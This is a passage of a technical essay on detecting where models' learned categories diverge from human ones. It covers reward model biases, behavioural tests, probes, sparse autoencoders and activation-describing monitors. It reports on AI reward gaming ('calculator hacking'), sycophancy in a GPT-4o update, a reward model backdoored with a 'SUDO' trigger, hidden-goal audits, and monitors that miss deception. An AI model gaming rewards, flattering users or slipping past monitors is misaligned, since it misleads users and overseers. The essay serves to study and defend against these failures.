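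They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the trained model writes new kinds of answers, which the reward model can misjudge in ways that the fixed set does not show. They examined 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none was reported with enough evidence to rule out a substitution. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward model and checking several features of the resulting answers, including length, confidence and flattery.

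### Image-text models as rewards

An image-text model like CLIP can supply a reward for a robot or other agent that acts in a visual world, without any preference comparisons. The designer describes the goal in a sentence, such as "the apple is on the plate", and the reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the camera image and the sentence. The designer doesn't have to program a test for every goal, but the meaning of the goal depends entirely on what the model learned in pretraining, and there are no comparisons to correct it.

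In experiments on CLIP's categories, a logo pasted into photographs made a CLIP-based classifier mistake other trucks for garbage trucks. A robot with a CLIP reward might similarly raise its score by pointing its camera at a crate labeled "apple". An agent in training tries many actions and repeats whatever raises its score, so it could find such errors even if nobody planted misleading text, as someone must in a classification test.

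CLIP may also give too little weight to the relation in the sentence. Few training batches contain both an apple on a plate and an apple beside one, so CLIP can usually match images with captions without distinguishing the two. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 when the apple is on the plate, 0.29 when it is beside the plate, and 0.32 when the robot holds it close to the camera. The robot then gets the most reward by holding the apple near the camera and never putting it down.

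A designer could subtract the image's similarity to a neutral sentence, such as "an apple and a plate", from the score, so that showing the two objects adds little by itself. The remainder is the part of the score that depends on the word "on". If the encoder hardly represents that relation, the remainder will be small and may reflect irrelevant details of the image.

Another option is to ask a vision-language model whether the apple is on the plate and use its answer as the reward. Such a model can evaluate the relation explicitly, but its answer may depend on how the question is worded, just as wording affected whether one model chose shape or texture. An agent trained on the answers could therefore learn different behaviour from two questions that mean the same thing to the designer.

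## Finding divergences by testing behaviour

An agent that trains on a flawed reward may find the flaw by trial and error. Developers can look for such flaws beforehand by giving a model chosen inputs and comparing its answers with people's. This requires no access to the model's internals, so the same method works on image classifiers, language models and reward models.

### The inputs on which the categories disagree

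Let M(x) be 1 if the model puts input x in a category and 0 if it doesn't, and define H(x) the same way for people. The tester looks for inputs where M(x) ≠ H(x). For the warehouse system that sorts by printed warnings, these are the vases in plain boxes and the pillows in boxes marked "fragile".

The overall rate of disagreement is a sum over groups of inputs:

overall rate = Σ (group's share of inputs) × (rate of disagreement in the group)

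If fragile goods in plain boxes make up 1% of all boxes and the system gets 40% of them wrong, they add only 0.4 percentage points to its error rate. A system with 97% accuracy would have 97.4% without the flaw, and few developers would investigate such a small difference.

The shares can change after testing. If a large supplier stops printing warnings and the group grows to 30% of all boxes, the same flaw adds 12 points. Optimization changes the shares too. If rare, high-scoring answers contain a flaw, picking the highest-scoring of many answers can make that flaw common in what users see.

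### Accuracy on the worst subgroup

Developers who already suspect that a model relies on a certain cue can divide the test data by that cue. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The researchers pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background.

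A ResNet-50 trained on these images had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, its errors lowered the average by only about half a percentage point. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land.

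Vision-language models that never trained on Waterbirds have similar trouble. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that every model it examined performed significantly worse on images without the usual background, although the pasted images look odd enough to cause some errors by themselves.

A network may score low on one group for reasons other than the suspected cue. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method for reducing shortcuts on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. To see how much of the difficulty came from the cue, they trained a second network with extra weight on the small groups, which makes the cue less useful. This network did much better than the ordinary network on the worst group in Waterbirds, but not on the worst group in NICO++, which may just be hard to recognize.

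### Changing one cue at a time

Subgroups usually differ in more than the suspected cue. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in that cue, such as the same vase in a marked box and in a plain one. If the cue is irrelevant to the human category, the model should give the same answer to both. A change of answer is called a flip. The cue-conflict and suppression tests for texture bias also alter chosen cues. Plug-in evaluation applies the idea to instructions by replacing a word with the model's own description of it.

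The number of pairs needed depends on how rare flips are. If a share p of all pairs would flip, the chance that n randomly chosen pairs contain no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, so 59 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. The number needed is roughly 3/p, or about 300 pairs for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A developer who sees no flips in 59 pairs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, but only for the kind of input sampled, so a test on pairs of vases doesn't establish the rate for light bulbs.

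A bias can also be too weak to change which answer a reward model prefers in any of the test cases. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how much editing an answer changes the gap between the model's scores for that answer and its rival.

The hard part of testing with text is changing only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. The reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which made it look as if an initial vowel lowered the score.

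Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. In the second rewrite, they had GPT-4o restore the initial vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions lacked the typing errors, so comparing them correctly showed that the vowel had no effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method in their study of flattery and jargon. The method is reliable if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects add to the score independently of the cue.

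### Searching for failing subgroups

A developer who doesn't yet suspect a particular divergence can start from the model's mistakes. Slice discovery algorithms cluster inputs by their embeddings and by whether the model got them wrong, and return clusters with many errors. A person then looks at each cluster and describes what its members have in common. *Domino* (2022), which introduced one of these algorithms, counts a subgroup as a failure if the model does worse inside it than outside it by more than a chosen margin.

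Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are right. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. The students wrote hypotheses like "broccoli on pizza", and the researchers measured the network's accuracy on new photographs that fitted each hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general.

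By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for another algorithm and 35% for random sets of mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random sets was clearly significant.

Clusters that were easy to describe did not produce more reliable hypotheses. When a hypothesis fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. An algorithm that looks for errors may return the pictures of broccoli on pizza that the network missed and leave out the ones the network got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats these clusters as a source of hypotheses, and offers a tool for testing a description by gathering all the examples that fit it.

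The embedding also limits what these algorithms can find. If the vases packed in plain boxes are scattered among many kinds of other goods in the embedding, they will not form a cluster.

Language models can also suggest biases to test for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them on edited answers and arrived at six candidate biases. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in language models that judge answers. Its list for the small model Qwen3-8B includes a preference for elaborate answers, which is easy to test. The list also includes "confirmation bias", but the textbook definition it gives is about a person's existing beliefs and is hard to apply to a model that judges answers. A language model describes candidate biases in human vocabulary, so it will probably miss cues that people have no words for. Exhaustive token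 search doesn't need a list of candidates, but it covers only one-token answers.

### UNMASK

A cue may predict the label in the data without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August, combine a search for such cues with a test of whether a text classifier relies on them. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, for instance depending on whether a sentence contains "never".
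2. Statistical tests select the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and repeat the check on another part.
3. The system looks at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier chooses the associated label unusually often there.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some examples while preserving their meaning. The short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the system concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

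They tried it on MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first two steps produced ten patterns, including known ones such as the two sentences sharing many words. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither model met the test's criterion for relying on it. In a manual check of 100 edited examples, 94 still had the correct label.

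On two collections of reviews labelled as positive or negative, 13 patterns had enough examples for the last step, and the system confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because words of praise are part of what makes a review positive. But an edit that removes one word of praise and keeps the review positive probably adds another, so a classifier that only counted such words would also pass.

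They also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferences between answers. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred, and on factual questions, headings helped predict the preference. A reward model could learn these shortcuts, but the researchers did not test any reward models to see whether they had.

One of the six subsets, Precise_IF, concerns following precise instructions. None of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests for this subset. It may have no surface cues, or it may have cues, such as topic or style, that a short true-or-false program cannot express. Ravuru and Srivastava say their method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

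### Allowing for disagreement among people

Some disagreement between a model and people arises because the category is vague. To measure how much, a tester needs several people's answers to each question. If a share p of people say yes, two people chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and a model that says yes disagrees with a random person with probability 1 − p.

If half of all people call a stove furniture, two people picked at random disagree about it 50% of the time. A model disagrees with a random person just as often, whichever answer it gives, so neither answer is evidence of a divergence. If 98% of people say that a vase is fragile, two people disagree about it 4% of the time, but a model that says no disagrees with people 98% of the time, so its answer is evidence of a divergence.

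Divided opinion can make a reward model look wrong even when it is compared with a majority vote. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair of answers, and the model always picks the more popular one. The majority of three randomly chosen people will still prefer the less popular answer 35% of the time, so the model will seem wrong on 35% of the pairs, although no model could do better. Bharadwaj and colleagues used majorities of three, so divided opinion could account for part of the 39.4% disagreement they found. It is less likely to explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the models disagreed with the majority more than half the time, because divided opinion alone cannot push disagreement above 50%, apart from sampling error.

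Many vague cases can together reveal a divergence that no single case would. If people are evenly split on every pair of answers, a grader's choice on any one pair is unremarkable. But if the grader picks the more flattering answer 80% of the time, it has a consistent preference that people lack. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also compared how often models and people chose the version with each feature.

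### Does "helpful" mean "long"?

Suppose a developer suspects that a grader's "helpful" category actually tracks length. The developer can't tell from ordinary answers, because thorough answers tend to be longer. Testing the suspicion requires answers in which length and useful content vary independently.

Padding a short answer can test whether a grader prefers length, but it is hard to add words without changing anything else. One example from Bharadwaj and colleagues expands a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise to 41 words. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so a grader could prefer it for its information or technical language rather than its length.

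A better test has four answers to each question, with either two or four useful facts in either a short or a long form. Suppose the grader's average scores are:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Four facts | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Extra facts add 1.0 to the score and extra length adds 0.2, so the grader has a mild bias towards length, but its "helpful" scores don't just measure length. If the long answer with two facts had scored 4.0 and the short one with four facts had scored 3.2, the developer's suspicion would have been right. People should judge the same answers, because they may also like some padding.

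The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. A grader for which "helpful" meant "long" would choose it almost every time, so length, or something added along with it, was only one influence. A developer needs about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split, which is more data than it takes to find a single flip.

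The length bias may be smaller still. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on several leading reward models in two ways, by comparing the scores of existing long and short answers and by rewriting each answer twice. The first method gave a much larger effect, and they suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of that method. Rewriting probably has different side effects in the two directions, since lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them. But that would make the effect of length look larger, so it doesn't explain why they found a small one.

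### What testing cannot separate

If two categories agree on every input in a test, no score calculated from the answers can show which one a model is using, however large the test is.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* how much an ordinary test can miss. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out examples.

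The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which word overlap and grammar point to different answers. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both statements use the same words. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the versions that used grammar and those that relied on shared words were in separate regions of the space of possible weights. The models therefore had internal differences that their scores on the ordinary test did not reveal.

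*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging and predictions from health records. Models with equivalent scores on held-out data behaved differently under more demanding tests, even when they differed only in their random seed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can also do well on unfamiliar data by accident, for instance because another unintended cue happens to work there, so a good score on one demanding test is not conclusive either.

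The choice of inputs therefore matters more than their number. Suppose waterbirds on land make up 1% of a set of photographs, and a classifier gets 40% of them wrong because of the background. A tester who draws photographs at random needs 748 for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error, and could easily mistake it for an ordinary one. Six photographs give the same chance if the tester thinks to collect only waterbirds on land. If the set contains no waterbirds on land, drawing more photographs from it will not reveal the problem.

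### Predicting failures after release

Inputs chosen to separate two cues can show which one a model uses, but they are a poor guide to how often the difference will matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One used difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. The other had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of real conversations with the previous model.

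For kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, though it did better on 8 of the 11 that changed most. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

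This is only indirect evidence about category divergence, because a model can misbehave while understanding what people want. The same AI graders labelled the replies before and after release, so if their category "deceiving the user" differs from the human one, the forecast can match the outcome while both are wrong about how often users were deceived.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release and began to withdraw the update three days later.

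The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials with small groups of users rely partly on the same ratings. Answers that users like and answers that are good for them are usually the same. Where they differ, the answers users like will score higher under both a reward and a trial that measure approval, so the trial is unlikely to expose the flaw.

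## Finding divergences by looking inside the model

A behavioural test can separate two cues only if it includes an input where they imply different answers. Looking inside the model might make such an input unnecessary. Suppose the warehouse system's activations contain one pattern for glass and another for a printed warning. A developer could check which pattern changes the system's decisions, even if every fragile item so far has come in a marked box.

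BiLRP provided this kind of early warning when it traced the similarity of two truck photographs to a logo, before the researchers had made any images in which the logo was misleading. But BiLRP highlights pixels, and a category like "honest" doesn't correspond to any pixels, so researchers who work on language models mostly study the activations themselves.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's activations, like the ones that predict shape from the activations of texture-biased networks. Probes take little compute to train, but an accurate one shows only that the activations contain information about the property or something correlated with it.

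Suppose a developer trains an honesty probe on answers from a model that was told either to answer truthfully or to lie. Every honest answer in the set is true, and every dishonest one is false and follows an instruction to lie. On this set, a probe that detects falsehood or the instruction to lie will be as accurate as one that detects dishonesty, and the developer will call it an honesty probe only because of how the answers were labeled.

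One control checks whether a probe has learned the task itself rather than reading the answer from the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) gave every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can do well only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one, and they found that popular probes had low selectivity. This control doesn't catch the faulty honesty probe, because falsehood is present in the activations.

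Catching that fault takes examples in which the cues don't occur together, such as honest mistakes and lies that happen to be true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) ran a similar test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did badly on negated versions of the statements. A probe for truth should reverse its answer when someone adds "not", so these probes had probably learned something else that correlated with truth in their training sentences.

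Another control is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the label implies. Fein and colleagues removed a direction from their reward models to reduce undue agreement with users, but the models also agreed less with users who were right, so by this test the direction represented agreement in general.

Negated statements and lucky lies are separating inputs, which inspection was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who uses a probe therefore still has to think of the rival cue.

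### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has chosen to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidates. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's activations h through a very wide layer in which few units are active at once:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each zⱼ is the activity of one feature, and column j of W₂ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The last term penalizes activity, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a few of its many thousands of features.

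The features come without names, so a person looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Because there can be millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* has language models write and score the descriptions.

Sparse autoencoders have found useful features, including OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an exercise in which teams searched a model for a goal that its trainers had hidden. A team that could only prompt the model failed to find it. In a later comparison of eight techniques, studying the training data and studying autoencoder features worked best, though the people running it already knew the answer.

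Researchers usually add a second network because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most of this mixing comes from flaws in early architectures. He reports that ordinary improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in one network's last layer easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, but they would still have to name them.

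### Features that skip some members

The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder: one broad feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several narrow ones in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three such features, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction few people would have thought to look for. Because features split, there is no single correct list of a model's categories to compare with the human list.

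Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues describe in *A is for Absorption* (2024), is more misleading. They studied first letters because everyone agrees which words start with S. They found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead and encoded the first letter as well.

The penalty on activity explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, "snake" has the activation s and "short" has the activation s + t. With one feature for each direction, "short" needs a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along (s + t)/√2 can reproduce that activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%.

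The feature for S then has to be inactive on "short". It can do this by measuring (s − t) · h, which is 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The autoencoder's reconstruction is still perfect, and the model itself still represents the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues checked hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing their size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem.

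Absorption occurs when one category contains another, as most everyday categories do. Common members are the most likely to have their own features, so a "bird" feature could be active for penguins but not for robins. Someone who looked only at that feature might conclude that the model represented birds strangely, even though the autoencoder caused the gap. A monitor that relied on the feature would also miss robins, with no sign of an error.

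Naming a feature from the inputs on which it is most active, as is usual, hides such gaps. Suppose a "fragile" feature is active for every fragile item except wine glasses, which make up 3% of fragile items. The 50 inputs on which it is most active will all be fragile. Even someone who drew fragile items at random and checked whether the feature was active would need about 100 items for a 95% chance of including a wine glass.

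### Unstable preferences in reward models

Features can be useful even if nobody names them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) uses unnamed features to detect when a reward model's preference depends on superficial wording. The researchers started with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly and altered the text without changing which answer was better.

In one version, GPT-4o reworded the parts of the answers that most affected the scores until the reward model preferred the worse answer. In another, the researchers gave the better answer a warning that the response might be harmful and gave the worse one a reassuring sentence. They also tested a reward model trained to reverse its preferences whenever the prompt contained "SUDO".

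They then trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from original ones using the differences between the two answers' features. On a set of conversations about harmful requests, it was 92% to 95% accurate for reworded pairs, depending on the reward model. With raw activations instead of these features, its accuracy was only 51% to 56%.

GPT-4o had reworded all of the altered pairs and none of the original ones, so the classifier could have been recognizing GPT-4o's style instead of an unstable preference. Testing the classifier on reworded pairs for which the preference did not flip would distinguish the two explanations.

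The researchers also tried to correct the preferences in two ways. One suppresses the features that the alterations make most active. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to its score a correction calculated from all the features. The table gives the results in per cent for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, including its score on RewardBench 2.

| | Altered pairs right | Original pairs right | RewardBench 2 |
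|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 100 | 83.0 |
| Rewording, features suppressed | 44.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Rewording, score corrected | 33.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| Added sentences, features suppressed | 60.5 | 74.8 | 57.9 |
| Added sentences, score corrected | 95.2 | 93.9 | 82.6 |

The first row is 0 and 100 because the researchers used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. Suppressing the features lowered this model's score on RewardBench 2 by more than 20 points, so they must also have been useful. A similar model built on Llama lost about six points.

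Correcting the score did little harm, but it repaired only 21% to 65% of the reworded pairs across the four reward models. Added sentences follow a pattern that a correction can learn to offset, while each rewording changes different words. For the "SUDO" trigger, the ranking of the two methods was reversed on these conversations. Suppressing features repaired 95% of pairs, while correcting the score repaired 21%.

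Both corrections are learned from examples of a known alteration. They can make a reward model less sensitive to a cue that someone has thought of, but they don't show what the model treats as a good answer.

### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe an activation in sentences instead of listing its features. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives an activation in its prompt and answers questions about it. *LatentQA* introduced an early version. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), oracles are trained to answer questions about a hidden system prompt, make yes-or-no classifications, and predict the words before or after the activation.

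Researchers have to know the right answers to the questions they train an oracle on, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The oracle's users therefore have to hope that it generalizes to questions whose answers researchers can't establish. The question also supplies the category, so an oracle asked whether the model is being honest will answer in terms of honesty, even if the model makes a different distinction.

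A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Training instead rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente's team measures by

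variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Preliminary training on summaries written by Claude gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions have helped explain a real misgrouping. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was classifying the user as a native Russian speaker based on slight and irrelevant cues. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers used the descriptions to find faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

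### How accurate the descriptions are

The descriptions often contain false details. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about a dynasty may name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced these errors by having a language model reward claims that the text confirmed and penalize claims that it contradicted. This worked as a short final phase of training, but when they applied it throughout, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

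A description can also be accurate only because the verbalizer guessed the text near the activation and described that, without revealing anything else about the model's state. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with models that were each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the models the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

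Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model represents but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

The results are less encouraging for identifying which cue a model is using. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A language model then had to judge from a description of Qwen's activations whether the square had caused the error. Its accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither further training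 nor a better design raised it further.

Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that work, several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input. If so, reading activations is a poor substitute for changing the input, at least with current tools.

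Reconstruction quality is a proxy for how useful a description is. On mathematics problems and the dating of books, the descriptions became less informative late in training even as the reconstructions improved. A verbalizer can raise its score by repeating the surrounding text, which helps the reconstructor but not the person reading the description.

### The naming problem

Every method so far ends with a person or a model attaching a human word to an internal pattern. To test whether a model's category "honest" matches the human one, a researcher first has to identify the model's category, usually by finding a pattern that is active on honest answers and calling it "honesty". But the human word also covers cases nobody has checked, and any divergence is likely to be among those. By using the name, the researcher assumes the match they set out to test.

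Hewitt and colleagues call this a problem of confirmation bias, because researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. They accept "sentiment" as a first label but would write it as "sentiment_M" (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that researchers have yet to identify.

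One defense of ordinary labels is that interventions can test them. If a feature represents rabbits, changing it should change what the model writes about rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

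The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the second line stopped ending in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

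Chlapanis and colleagues used the same kind of test on two Gemma 3 models and found autoencoder features that tracked human ratings of how physical or social a word is. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the matching type. Nadaf's removal of the shared recklessness directions is stronger evidence of the same kind, because removing random directions had almost no effect.

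These experiments rule out labels for patterns that have no effect on the model, but they are much weaker evidence about where a category ends. Strengthening the "starts with S" feature would probably make a model produce more words that start with S, even though the feature skips "short". In the warehouse, the system would set more boxes aside whether the strengthened pattern meant "fragile" or "marked as fragile".

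A better experiment would compare the two labels. The developer could find the pattern for glass in pictures of windows and the pattern for warnings in pictures of signs, then add each separately to the activation for an ordinary box. If only the warning pattern makes the system set the box aside, the system is probably using the warning. This experiment doesn't require a vase in a plain box, but it works only if the developer has thought of both cues. An artificial activation also may not affect the system as a real box would.

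The naming problem is harder to notice when descriptions are in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers label a sparse autoencoder's features afterwards, by inspection, whereas a natural language autoencoder writes in ordinary English from the start. A penalty keeps its wording close to the summaries it first learned from, so people can read it.

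But the reconstructor is also a trained model, and it may not use words the way people do. Suppose the verbalizer writes "fragile" whenever the activation represents a printed warning, and the reconstructor learns to turn "fragile" back into that activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the word would mislead a human reader. Gemma's use of "lack" for short answers shows that models can attach unexpected meanings to ordinary words.

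### From full explanations to monitors

Interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had hoped to break models down into components and explain how these produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

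Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic is starting to base its monitoring of deployed models on such tools. The work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

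Verbalizers also take a lot of compute to run on everything a model processes. The published ones write about 130 tokens for each activation, and a transcript can contain thousands of activations. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, describing a well-chosen 5% of the positions kept about 96% of the chance of finding a relevant description.

Whoever builds such a monitor has to decide which descriptions count as relevant. A monitor that looks for mentions of deception can catch a model if the verbalizer describes its activations as deceptive, but it could miss a model whose activations represent its misleading replies as reassurance.
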